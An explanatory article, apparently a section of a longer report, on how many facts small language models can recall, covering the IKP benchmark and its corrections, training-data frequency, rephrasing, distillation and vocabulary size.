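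The reference models also have an advantage on the tiers they define. Tier 1 consists of questions that Qwen 2.5 0.5B answered correctly, so it gets 94% on that tier, well above Gemma 3 1B, which has about twice as many parameters. Qwen 2.5 7B benefits in the same way on tier 2, where it gets 97%. The scores of the other small models are a fairer guide to what models of their size know.

Small differences between rows may be due to chance. Each tier has about 190 questions on average after a clean-up, so a score of 31% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. So Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B can't be reliably separated on tier 3, but both are clearly behind Gemma 4 31B. Li ran each model only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

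### What the scores mean for "broad" knowledge

If "broad knowledge" means what most educated people know, a good 3B model has most of it. The four models in the table with between 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters correctly answer at least 95% of tier 1 questions and between 79% and 89% of tier 2 questions, such as who composed the *Enigma Variations*. They correctly answer between 17% and 40% of tier 3 questions, which include school history such as the Battle of Hastings. Models with around 1 billion parameters answer only about half of tier 2 questions correctly.

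Llama 3.2 3B scores 31% on tier 3 and 7% on tier 4, the tiers relevant to facts on Wikipedia. These scores show that a 3B model recalls little about entities that have their own page but few readers, though they do not measure the share of Wikipedia it knows.

These scores are well below the capacity estimates, which assume a model that learns only facts and sees each one about a thousand times. The models in the table also had to learn many other things and probably saw most of these facts far less often.

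3B models recall very few long-tail facts. Llama 3.2 3B gets 2% on tier 5 and zero on tiers 6 and 7. Ministral 3B does a little better, with 11%, 3% and 5%, though some of that will be luck. The long-tail tiers also cover a narrow range of topics, as 43% of the questions in tiers 5 to 7 are about computer scientists. A model trained on more text about film or football might recall many obscure facts that Li's questions don't cover.

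### Faults in the first version

The scores above come from a revised test. In the first version, Li deducted a point for every wrong answer. Benjamin and Lawrence checked its results in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026). Li had produced the code and most of the original paper with a coding agent, and Benjamin and Lawrence suspected that nobody had read either closely. They found that the code raised every negative tier score to zero, although the paper stated that it did not.

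This floor mattered most for small models, which tend to guess when larger ones decline to answer. Models under 1 billion parameters averaged about 5% with the floor and −39% without it, because their wrong answers far outnumbered their right ones. Removing the floor lowered the average for models above 500 billion parameters only from 57% to 51%. It also weakened the relationship between size and score, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815.

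Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged about 130 of the 1,400 questions, a little over 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name that at least two well-cited people share. One Wikidata question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, with Greenland as the answer, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. A hand-written question about the highest peak in Bangladesh relied on an outdated survey. They also pointed out a bug that recorded failed network requests as refusals, so a model could lose points because of a bad connection.

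Most of the faulty questions are in the upper tiers, so they hardly affect a 3B model's results. A small model would have earned nothing on a question about an obscure researcher even if the question had been answerable. The floor was a bigger problem for small models because it hid how often they give confident wrong answers.

Li accepted the criticism and changed the test. Wrong answers now score zero, the same as refusals, so tier scores can't go negative and the floor no longer matters. Li also removed 89 ambiguous or wrong questions, fewer than Benjamin and Lawrence had flagged, because Li set a higher bar for treating a shared name as a problem. The clean-up raised R² from 0.900 to 0.910. In a separate check of the Wikidata questions, Li found some wrong answers in the key, such as a founding year of 2015 for Makran Medical College in Pakistan, which opened in 2017. Every corrected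 question moved from tier 7 down to tier 5, because some of the reference models had already answered them correctly.

The new scoring favors guessing, because a model that answers every question will get a few right by chance, while declining to answer earns no points. The Gemma models rarely decline, which may help explain why Gemma 3 4B scores 13% on tier 7 and Llama 3.2 3B scores 0%.

Benjamin and Lawrence tried to refute Li's main conclusions, and three held up. The most important one here is that recall rises with the logarithm of size. They found a slope of about 0.15 in every reasonable subset of the models, including those of up to 30 billion parameters and the dense models alone. Their tests also supported Li's findings that recall at a given size has not improved over time and that a mixture-of-experts model's total size predicts recall better than its active size. Li's estimates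 of the undisclosed sizes of commercial models did not hold up. The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion after they removed the floor and the faulty questions.

The part of IKP that bears on small models is fairly sound. One weakness is that the hardest questions come from only two sources, Wikidata and the researcher catalogues. Benjamin and Lawrence thought this might be a bigger problem than the ambiguous names, but they did not have time to measure its effect. Others can check the effect, because AIMS's *IKP*, a page from a group at Stanford University, gives the results for each question.

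### Noise at the smallest sizes

Below about half a billion parameters, scores on individual tiers stop being a reliable measure of recall. Google's Gemma 3 270M gets 30% on tier 1, which covers facts like the capital of Norway, and 17% on the obscure facts in tier 5. The Gemma models with 4 billion and 31 billion parameters score lower on tier 5, but a model that misses most of the best-known facts can't hold more of the obscure ones than a model over a hundred times its size.

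Guessing explains some of this. Half of tier 5 is about computer scientists, and about 18% of all the researchers in the test work on computer security. A model that always answered "computer security" would get half a point for each of those people, or between 4% and 5% on the tier. Guessed founding years are occasionally right too. More than half of the 17% is still unexplained, and it is safest to ignore it.

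SmolLM2 360M's results are even stranger. It gets 18% on tier 7, close to GPT-5.5's 20%, while SmolLM2 1.7B gets 3%. Its overall score of 28.4% is about what the line gives for a model with 2 billion parameters. Gemma 3 270M, by contrast, has an overall score of 14.3%, almost exactly what the line gives for its size, even though its scores on individual tiers don't follow the expected pattern. A good fit at the bottom of the range is therefore weak evidence of what a model knows.

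One remedy is to measure how well guessing alone does. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) does this for factual questions from YAGO, another database of facts. It compares eleven models, including Llama 3.2 3B and all three sizes of SmolLM2, with a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of question. For citizenship, for example, the baseline might always answer "the United States". A small model has shown knowledge only if it beats that baseline. A similar baseline for Li's upper tiers would separate the few points that small models get through knowledge from those they get by chance.

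The problem is milder for models of about 3 billion parameters. Most of their score comes from tiers 1 to 3, where they do far better than guessing and larger models consistently do better than they do. Scores of a few percent on tiers 5 to 7 should count as zero.

### Other closed-book tests

Developers rarely publish factual test results for their smallest models, so there is little to compare with IKP. Li notes that the published SimpleQA scores are mostly for large and fairly large models. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, and its published results cover only leading commercial models. The best of them in September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 on a 100-point scale that combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. Models allowed to use tools such as search scored almost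 perfectly, so the questions test recall only when models have no such tools.

The SimpleQA Verified team removed wrong and ambiguous questions from SimpleQA, the same kinds of fault that Benjamin and Lawrence found in Li's test. The average score across models hardly changed, although a few models did significantly better or worse. Similarly, when Li removed the 89 questions, the size estimates for the leading models moved by less than 5%. Faulty questions seem to add noise to these tests without changing the overall results much.

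Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is the most useful independent check, because it covers small models from 2026. A language model wrote its 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself instead of relying on developers' figures. The accuracy score counts a declined question as a miss, as IKP does now.

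Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%, compared with 9% for MiniCPM5-2B and 16% for its somewhat larger rival in Liquid AI's comparison. The best large model therefore answers four to seven times as many questions correctly as these small ones. On Li's tiers 3 and 4 combined, GPT-5.5 answers about five times as many correctly as Llama 3.2 3B. The tests use different questions and models, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is similar in size once the easiest facts are excluded.

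MiniCPM5-2B's 9% is a limited measure of what it knows. AA-Omniscience covers professional subjects and has no questions as easy as Li's tier 1, so a low score doesn't show whether a model knows the capital of Norway. The score also depends on how willing a model is to guess. MiniCPM5-1B, a smaller model from the same family, has the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis lists. It gives wrong answers to only 1% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly and declines nearly all the others. MiniCPM5-2B also declines often, so it may have more facts stored than its score suggests.

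## How training data decides which facts are stored

Llama 3.2 3B correctly answers 95% of Li's easiest questions and almost none of the hardest, although both groups often have the same kind of answer, such as a year. The years it misses take no more bits to store than the years it gets right, but they appear far less often in the training text. A small model stores only a fraction of the facts in its training text, and repetition largely determines which ones.

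### Why repetition matters

One mention of a fact shifts the parameters only slightly, and later passages about other things shift many of the same parameters in other directions. Most of the effect disappears if the fact never comes up again. When a fact comes up hundreds of times, the small shifts add up until the model can recall it reliably.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies. The models stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact and 2 bits after 1,000. Reaching 2 bits takes twenty times as much text, because the model must see twice as many facts ten times as often. A 3B model would need about 440 billion tokens of biographies to reach 1 bit per parameter and nearly 9 trillion to reach 2.

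Ordinary text also repeats facts very unevenly. Zipf's law describes this pattern, with the kth most common item appearing at a frequency proportional to 1/k^α. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) estimated α at 1.23 for 65,026 research concepts in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications.

Suppose the facts in a small collection of text follow the same curve, and the most common fact appears a million times. The table shows how many facts reach each level of exposure when a model trains on the original text once, on ten times as much similar text, or on the original text ten times.

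| Exposures per fact | Original text, once | Ten times as much similar text | Original text, ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 275 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 100 or more | 1,800 | 11,600 | 11,600 |
| 1 or more | 75,500 | 491,000 | 75,500 |

Only about 2% of the facts in the original text reach 100 exposures. Collecting more text brings thousands more facts to that level, but it also adds hundreds of thousands of new rare facts, so the share stays at 2%. Repeating the original text raises the share to 15%. A real training set contains far more facts, but these shares depend only on α, so they would be the same if its facts followed the same curve.

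By 2023, Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, had found that models answer a question more accurately when more training documents mention the entity it concerns. Li cites the same paper as showing that accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count within the BLOOM family of open models (R² = 0.98). Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that models answer reliably from their own parameters only about popular entities and need retrieved documents for the rest.

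Most developers do not publish their training text, so outsiders have to estimate how often a given fact appears in it. For *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025), a team from Fudan University and ByteDance avoided this problem by training models of 1.6 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens of known text. They also included TinyLlama, an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on part of the same data. For each of 12,468 facts, they counted the paragraphs in the training text that contain both the subject and the answer. This count alone predicted recall fairly well, with R² between 0.68 and 0.75 for the four models.

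The prediction improved when the team also allowed for how common the subject and the answer each are. In their example, "Apple" appears in many contexts unrelated to the company, so the word points less clearly to Cupertino than "NVIDIA" does to that company's headquarters. Their final measure also accounts for model size. It takes a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the text links subject and answer, and raises it to the power 1 + 1/Φ, where Φ is the number of parameters in billions. For a 3B model the exponent is 1.33, which lowers a strong link of 0.9 only to 0.87 but a weak link of 0.3 to 0.20. For a 30B model the exponent is 1.03 and both scores hardly change. With this adjustment R² reached 0.84 to 0.86, and including size helped most for the two smallest models. Small models therefore seem to lose weakly supported facts first.

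### Trading size against frequency

Smith and colleagues combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from energy (8.6 million works in OpenAlex) to school dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works). References suit this test because a model can't work out their authors, years and journals from general knowledge, and a program can check them.

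The models produced 8,913 references. SourceVerify, an automated checking service, looked each one up in OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other catalogues, then compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier. Matches raised the reference's score and contradictions lowered it. Kimi K2, a large language model, judged whether each reference was relevant to the topic. The two results were multiplied to give a quality score between 0 and 1.

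Four people rated 288 of the references by hand and agreed with the service 94% of the time. In every disagreement, the service had failed to confirm a real paper. One author co-founded SourceVerify, so the others ran this check and left that author's ratings out of the results.

The formula comes from the 16 dense models whose size is public, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

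$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, which stands in for how much the training text covers it. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is nearly flat at both ends and steepest where its value is 0.5. Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and topic frequency adds another 18%. Of the full set of 38 models, 37 gave better references on topics with more works.

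Smith and colleagues explain the curve as a signal competing with noise. A model holds more facts than it has separate places to store them, so facts overlap and interfere with each other during recall. Interpretability researchers call this overlap superposition. More exposures to a fact strengthen its signal, and more parameters reduce the interference. The data fit this account, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

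The coefficients imply that a topic must be about 1,650 times as frequent for a 3B model to match a 30B one. The 30B model has ten times the parameters, which adds 1.48 × log₁₀ 10 = 1.48 inside the brackets. Each tenfold increase in a topic's frequency adds only 0.46, so the 3B model needs 1.48 / 0.46 = 3.22 tenfold increases to match it. The published error margins give a range of about 600 to 5,500 times.

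For example, OpenAlex lists 1,331 works on insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria, and the formula gives a 30B model a quality of 0.17 on that topic. A 3B model would reach 0.17 only on a topic with about 2.2 million works, more than climate change has. The formula gives a 3B model only 0.22 on energy, the largest topic in the study, and 0.02 on rural school dropout.

The factor of 1,650 applies to topic size, not to the number of exposures a 3B model needs for each fact. A larger topic has more papers repeating its main facts, but it also has more facts. If mentions of each fact grew only with the square root of topic size, 1,650 times as many works would mean about 40 times as many mentions of each fact. Larger topics also make the task easier, because a model can choose its ten references from millions of valid ones.

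The study included no dense 3B model. The nearest in size, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 4B, both scored about 0.08, near the flat bottom of the curve, where models mostly fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could verify only 22. Eight of its nine references for political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. For models this small, we can learn little from the formula except that they recall few references on any topic.

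Training also makes a large difference that the formula leaves out. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while the same-sized Qwen3 8B scored 0.05 when it answered without a separate reasoning stage. The study only observed existing models, so it can't show that frequency causes better recall. Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments are stronger evidence for that.

Comparing papers within topics gives further support for the link with frequency. Smith and colleagues looked up the citation counts of the papers each model recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405B version, so the larger model's recall extended further into less-cited work.

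The least-covered topics remain hard even for very large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, and both figures are far beyond the sizes they tested.

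### Mentions of the fact itself

How often a topic appears in training data is a crude guide to whether a model will recall a particular fact about it, because text about a famous thing may rarely mention that fact. Li concludes that recall depends on how many documents state the fact and attach it to the right name, which Li calls effective mention frequency. Nobody has counted these documents directly for these models, so the evidence comes from indirect measures.

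For the questions from Wikidata, Li correlated two measures of an entity's fame with the share of models that answered correctly. The correlation was 0.50 for the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the entity. It was 0.77 for views of the English Wikipedia page, measured on a subset of 78 questions, and adding the number of language editions to page views did not improve the prediction. Li's explanation is that page views follow how much people write about something in English, which is closer to the models' training data.

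Questions about names and questions about years show the difference between a famous entity and a frequently stated fact.

| Wikipedia language editions | Questions | Models that recall the name | Models that recall the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 126 | 30% | 26% |
| 6 to 15 | 127 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 73% | 47% |

Models do almost equally badly on names and years for obscure entities, but the gap is 26 points for the best-known ones. Texts about a famous bridge repeat its name, but few mention the year it opened. Models do slightly worse on years for the best-known entities than for the middle group, though this may be chance because there were only 39 questions.

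Whether a model knows a founding year also depends on the kind of entity. Models know the founding years of journals about 20 points more often than the journals' fame would suggest, and those of towns and other places about 31 points less often. Li points out that citations repeatedly put a journal's name next to a date, while a town's founding date usually appears in the history section of one page. Models know university founding years about 12 points more often than expected, so Hunan Normal University belongs to one of the better-documented groups.

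Among computer scientists with similar numbers of citations, models recognized 44.6% of those with distinctive names and 22.6% of those with common East Asian names, such as a two-character Chinese name or a surname with a single initial. Text about several people who share a name trains the model toward conflicting predictions, as the many uses of "Apple" do. Part of the gap may come from ambiguous questions about shared names, 59 of which Li removed from the final scores.

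Citation counts also leave out much of what people write about a researcher, and they explain only about a third of the variation in who gets recognized. Researchers behind a widely used piece of software, or anything else with its own Wikipedia page, had recognition rates of at least 86% regardless of citation count. Others averaged 34%. Tutorials, course notes and documentation often name a popular tool's author along with the tool, while academic authors are named mostly in reference lists.

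### Low-quality text and how to offset it

Useful facts also compete with everything else in the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by mixing their biographies with junk. One-eighth of the tokens came from biographies of people the models were supposed to learn. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other invented people, who each appeared 0.2 times or less on average, too rarely for any model to learn much about them.

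The junk still cut capacity for the useful facts by a factor of up to 20 when each useful fact had 100 exposures. More repetition made up for most of the loss. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, capacity with junk was 3 times lower at 300 exposures, 1.5 times lower at 600, and 1.3 times lower at 1,000.

If the results scale to 3 billion parameters, a model that could hold 60 million 50-bit facts from clean text with 100 exposures would hold about 3 million from the mixture. The experiments used much smaller models and at most a million people in the useful data, so these numbers are only rough estimates of the effect.

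Highly repetitive junk did not reduce the model's capacity for useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found this when they replaced the 100 million people with 1,000, so that the same few biographies came up constantly. A likely reason is that the model soon learns to predict repetitive text well, so training on it makes only small corrections. Biographies that are always new keep producing large corrections, which disturb the parameters that hold useful facts.

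Marking useful text removes much of the damage from junk data. When Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token in front of every useful biography, the capacity loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. In the 3B example, that raises the total from 3 million facts to 30 million. At 300 exposures, capacity matched the level for 100 exposures without junk. The models were not told what the token meant, but learned to favor the text after it because its facts recurred.

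A developer can do the same by writing the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of every document. Marking the junk also works in the experiments, but is less practical on the web, where junk comes from countless sites.

The factor of 20 is probably too high for web text. In the experiment, the junk had the same form as the useful biographies, so without the token nothing distinguished them. On the web, a model can partly distinguish a product listing from an encyclopedia article by the wording alone.

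### Why varied wording helps

Repetition helps most when the wording changes. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one fixed biography of each person. The models could reproduce the text but answer almost no questions about the people, even after training on examples of such questions.

The likely reason is which cues the model can use. If every copy of a biography gives the date of birth, home town and university in the same order and in identical sentences, the model can predict the university from the whole passage before it, without connecting it to the person's name. A question supplies only the name, so the model lacks the cue it relied on. In the main experiments, varying the sentences and their order allowed about 11 trillion possible biographies per person. The name was the only cue that stayed the same, so the model had to connect the facts to it.

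A well-known fact, such as Oslo being the capital of Norway, appears in training data in many wordings because thousands of writers have stated it. A rare fact may appear in only one sentence that other websites copy word for word. A 3B model could then train on that sentence often enough to repeat it but still fail to answer a question about the fact.

One remedy is to have a larger model rewrite each page many times, which repeats the facts in different wording. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version of this by having Meta's LLaMA2 write 40 biographies of each of up to 1 million people. The models stored slightly less than before because LLaMA2 added irrelevant details, usually different ones each time, that took up space. Rewriting therefore works best if the rewriter sticks to the facts on the original page.

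Rephrasing resembles the last column of the Zipf table because it repeats chosen facts without adding new rare ones. Increasing a fact's mentions from 10 to 100 brings it to the number of exposures at which models in the biography experiments stored about 1 bit per parameter. But the extra mentions don't increase the model's capacity, so if a developer rewrites a million pages for a model that is already full, the facts in those pages will replace others.

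### Choosing text for a small model

Some developers choose the text for a small model with this trade-off in mind. They keep web pages that explain things well and add synthetic textbook-style text written by a larger model. Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known example. TinyStories, a collection of synthetic stories in the vocabulary of a young child, takes the idea much further. Textbooks explain the same methods many times and mention relatively few dates and names, so a model trained on such text should reason well for its size but store fewer facts.

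Phi-3-mini's score fits this expectation. The model has 3.8 billion parameters and gets 28.9% on IKP, while SmolLM2 1.7B, with less than half as many parameters, gets 30.1%. Li's line gives 33% for a model of Phi-3-mini's size, and 28.9% is typical of a model with 2 billion parameters.

SmolLM2 leads Phi-3-mini overall only because of tiers 5 to 7, where small models' scores are mostly luck. On tiers 1 to 4, both models average between 49% and 50%, while Llama 3.2 3B averages 55%. Phi-3-mini beats SmolLM2 on tier 3, by 26% to 17%, but loses on the easier tiers. So Phi-3-mini recalls about as much as SmolLM2, a model half its size.

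This is only one model, and its score is within the normal scatter around the line, so the training data may not fully explain it. Microsoft's later Phi-4, with 15 billion parameters, scores 43.2%, almost exactly on the line. The Phi approach therefore does not always reduce recall, though a larger model can devote capacity to methods with less effect on the facts it stores.

Li's results suggest that distillation from a larger model adds few facts to the smaller one. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scores 70.3%. Its developer used R1's answers to train a student based on Llama 3.3 70B. The student learned R1's style of reasoning but scores 57.2%, against 56.8% for the original Llama.

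The training examples were mostly worked solutions to problems, so this did not test how many facts distillation can transfer. A student trained on millions of pages that a teacher wrote about obscure universities would learn some of those facts. It would still need many exposures and enough capacity to store them, regardless of how much more knowledge the teacher has. Training on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text probably helps less with facts than with other material, because a sentence that gives the year 1938 already contains the whole answer.

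Distillation can also pass on mistakes. Li compared the wrong answers that pairs of models give to rare questions. Models from different companies usually share none, because each question has many possible wrong answers. But Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shares between 36% and 50% of its wrong answers with each of several models from other companies, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Li thinks heavy training on a mixture of other models' outputs would explain this. A wrong founding year takes as many bits to store as the right one, so a small model that copies its teacher's errors wastes some of its limited space.

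### More text for a model that is already full

Developers now train small models for a very long time. LFM3-1.7B was trained on 13,000 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 900 for the 1.6B model from Fudan and ByteDance. Whether the extra text adds facts depends on whether the model is limited by how often it has seen each fact or by how much its parameters can hold.

Longer training helps if the number of exposures is what limits storage. A fact that appeared 30 times will appear 300 times in ten times as much similar text, and the biography experiments suggest that this can be enough for a model to keep a fact it would otherwise lose. But for a model that was already full at 100 exposures per fact, ten times as much text could at most about double the number of facts stored, and would add fewer if most of the new text is junk.

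Beyond that point, the model's capacity limits how many facts it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that even longer training would raise the figure of 2 bits per parameter, though Basareh and colleagues disagree. Morris and colleagues found that once a model is full, training it on more text makes it memorize less of each passage. New facts replace old ones, or the model stores several facts only partly and recalls none of them reliably.

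Li's comparison of models over time suggests that real models are close to this limit, or at least that longer training has not helped much. Between 2023 and 2026, recall in models of a given size improved by an estimated 0.13 points a month, with a margin of error that includes zero. If recall had improved as fast as scores on reasoning tests, it would have gained about 1.3 points a month. Li did not record how long each model trained, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of longer training from other changes in training.

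More training text can still change which facts a full model holds. If a developer adds ten thousand pages on Chinese universities and repeats them in varied wording, a 3B model can learn that Hunan Normal University opened in 1938 and when neighboring universities opened. Each date takes up a few bits that the model would otherwise have used for something else, perhaps film plots or the rules of a programming language. The developer can find out what was lost only by testing the model.

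## How vocabulary size affects stored knowledge

The size of a model's token vocabulary, which the developer sets before training, affects how many parameters are left for facts. The token vocabulary is the fixed list of text pieces that the model reads and writes. It differs from the word vocabulary, which is the range of different words in the training text, and one can be large while the other is small. A model with 8,000 tokens can write any English word by combining pieces, while a model with 262,144 tokens trained only on children's stories would hold very few facts.

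A large token vocabulary takes up a noticeable share of a small model's parameters, but it probably lowers a 3B model's score on Li's test by at most about 2 points. Limiting which words appear in the training text has a much larger effect, because it removes most facts from that text.

### What each token costs

A model stores a list of learned numbers for every token. These lists are the rows of the embedding table, and each row is as long as the model is wide. When the model reads a token, it looks up that token's row and passes the numbers to the first layer. After the last layer, a table of the same shape converts the result into a score for every token that could come next. Many small models use one table for both jobs. With V tokens and a width of d, the vocabulary therefore costs

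$$N_{\text{vocab}} = V \times d \quad\text{(one shared table)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad 2 \times V \times d \quad\text{(two tables)}$$

Llama 3.2 3B has 128,256 tokens, a width of 3,072, and one embedding table shared between input and output. The table has 394 million parameters, or 12% of the model. Mistral's newer Ministral 3 3B has 131,072 tokens at the same width, which takes 403 million parameters, also 12%. Qwen 2.5 7B has separate input and output tables, each with about 545 million parameters according to *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026). Together they make up 14% of that model.

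The embedding table takes up a larger share of the parameters in smaller models. Google's Gemma 3 270M has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and a width of 640, so the table uses about 168 million of its 270 million parameters, leaving only about 100 million for the layers. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, trained a family of transformers with the same vocabulary size of 8,000 tokens. The table makes up 20% of the 16-million-parameter model but only 2% of the 550-million-parameter model, because a model's width grows much more slowly than its total size. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Solar Open Technical Report*, call the overhead negligible above 100 billion parameters.

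At a width of 3,072, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 262,144 tokens adds 707 million parameters to the embedding table. At 2 bits per parameter, that many parameters could store 1.4 billion bits, or about 28 million facts of 50 bits each. If the larger table replaced parameters that would otherwise store facts, and stored none itself, a model that could hold 120 million such facts would lose nearly a quarter of them. A developer could instead keep the layers the same size and make the model larger, which would add 1.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

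Each extra token takes 3,072 parameters, or about 6,100 bits of capacity, which is enough to store about 120 facts of 50 bits each. Picking out one name from a pool of 160 million takes only about 27 bits. Giving a name its own token therefore uses far more capacity than identifying it requires, and makes sense only for names and words that appear very often.

### What a larger vocabulary buys

The main benefit is shorter text. With more tokens to choose from, a model can cover the same sentence in fewer steps, which saves computation in training and use. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, fitted a formula to tokenizers of between 1,000 and about a million entries:

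$$\text{tokens per character} = 0.0064\,(\ln V)^2 - 0.1581\,\ln V + 1.2047$$

The table compares this saving with the number of parameters the vocabulary uses in a 3B model with a width of 3,072 and one shared embedding table. The fourth column gives the number of 50-bit facts those parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

| Tokens in the vocabulary | Parameters in the table | Share of a 3B model | Facts those parameters could hold | Tokens per 1,000 characters |
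|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 98 million | 3% | 4 million | 253 |
| 65,536 | 201 million | 7% | 8 million | 238 |
| 128,256 | 394 million | 13% | 16 million | 231 |
| 262,144 | 805 million | 27% | 32 million | 228 |

Increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,256 tokens reduces the number of tokens needed to encode a text by 9%. Doubling it again saves only 1% more and adds another 411 million parameters. These estimates come from a formula based on English text, and a multilingual model has more to gain from a larger vocabulary. Tokens that suit English split Greek or Japanese into small fragments, so a vocabulary has to include tokens for each language the model is meant to handle well.

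In *Large Vocabulary Size Improves Large Language Models*, Takase, Ri and colleagues (2024) built separate vocabularies for English and Japanese. Increasing the vocabulary size from 5,000 to 500,000 reduced the number of tokens in their English training text by 23% and in their Japanese text by 48%.

A vocabulary that serves only one language does not need to be huge. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) compares the vocabularies of current models with dedicated 24,000-token vocabularies for each language. On Croatian text, Gemma 3's 262,000-token vocabulary needs 0.314 tokens per character and the dedicated one needs 0.242, or 23% fewer. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, processing the same Greek text takes 4.5 times as long with Qwen 3's vocabulary as with a dedicated one, and twice as long with Llama 3's. Even English takes 26% longer with Gemma 3's vocabulary. A 3B model for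 one language could therefore have a small embedding table and still split text into few tokens.

*MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes the choice of vocabulary size for a much smaller model, a Turkish one with 150 million parameters. A vocabulary of 64,000 tokens needed 2.6% fewer tokens per word than one of 50,000, but the extra embedding rows would have taken 10.7 million parameters, about 7% of the model. The final model uses the 50,000-token vocabulary.

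A larger vocabulary also keeps more names whole, and the row for a whole name can hold information about the people who bear it.

### How a model puts a split name back together

Before a model can recall when Hunan Normal University opened, it has to combine the tokens of the name. It does this in its first few layers, at the position of the name's last token.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama 2 7B combines the pieces of split English words. They replaced the internal values of one run with those from another, one component at a time, and checked which replacements changed the outcome. Most of the combining happens in two steps in a single early layer. Attention carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece's row from the embedding table.

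Longer names take more layers to recognize. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". In layers 1 to 3, the numbers at the last token represent only Wales, the country. By layers 4 and 5 they represent the title Princess of Wales, and in layer 6 Diana herself. A 3B model such as Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, so a name like this would use about a fifth of them.

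The model needs stored knowledge for this step too, because the separate pieces don't indicate that together they name a particular person. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, information about the individual token fades quickly at the last position of names such as "Neil Young". The paper takes this as a sign that the model treats the whole name as a single item in an implicit vocabulary, which exists in the layers and has no rows in the table.

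A model can recognize many words that its tokenizer splits into pieces, but this implicit vocabulary has gaps. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) tried to read the full word from the model's internal numbers at the word's last piece. This usually worked after three to five layers, though some words took up to 15, and it never worked for 23% of the split words. The method may have missed some words that the model did recognize, so the true share could be lower.

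Once the model has identified the name, later layers fetch the attribute. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that still lets a model produce a fact such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. According to the paper, some of these layers draw part of the answer from the parameters, while others change it into a form the model can use. This matches Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a single fact depends on many layers.

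The answer then has to reach the end of the prompt, where the model writes its next token. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) tested when this happens by copying internal activations from a prompt about one entity into a prompt that asked the same question about another. In the early and middle layers, copying at the name's position switched the answer to the first entity's 90% to 100% of the time, and copying at the final position did so about 2% of the time. In the late layers, the pattern reversed.

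Models also have more trouble recalling answers that are split into several tokens than answers of one token, according to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). The first token is the hardest and takes the most layers to find, while the remaining tokens are easier.

### Whether embedding parameters store facts

Ordinary layer parameters can help with any fact because the model uses them for every token, while a row of the embedding table helps as input only when its token appears in the text. The table could hold many facts in Basareh and colleagues' experiments because each entity had its own token, but a row for "Normal" is shared by every university, school and town with that word in its name.

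The capacity experiments don't settle how vocabulary size affects stored knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of different tokens used to write their invented facts and still found about 2 bits per parameter. This shows that capacity doesn't depend on how many tokens the answers draw on, but they did not test an embedding table with many rows that a given fact doesn't use. Lu and colleagues left the embedding table out of their parameter count.

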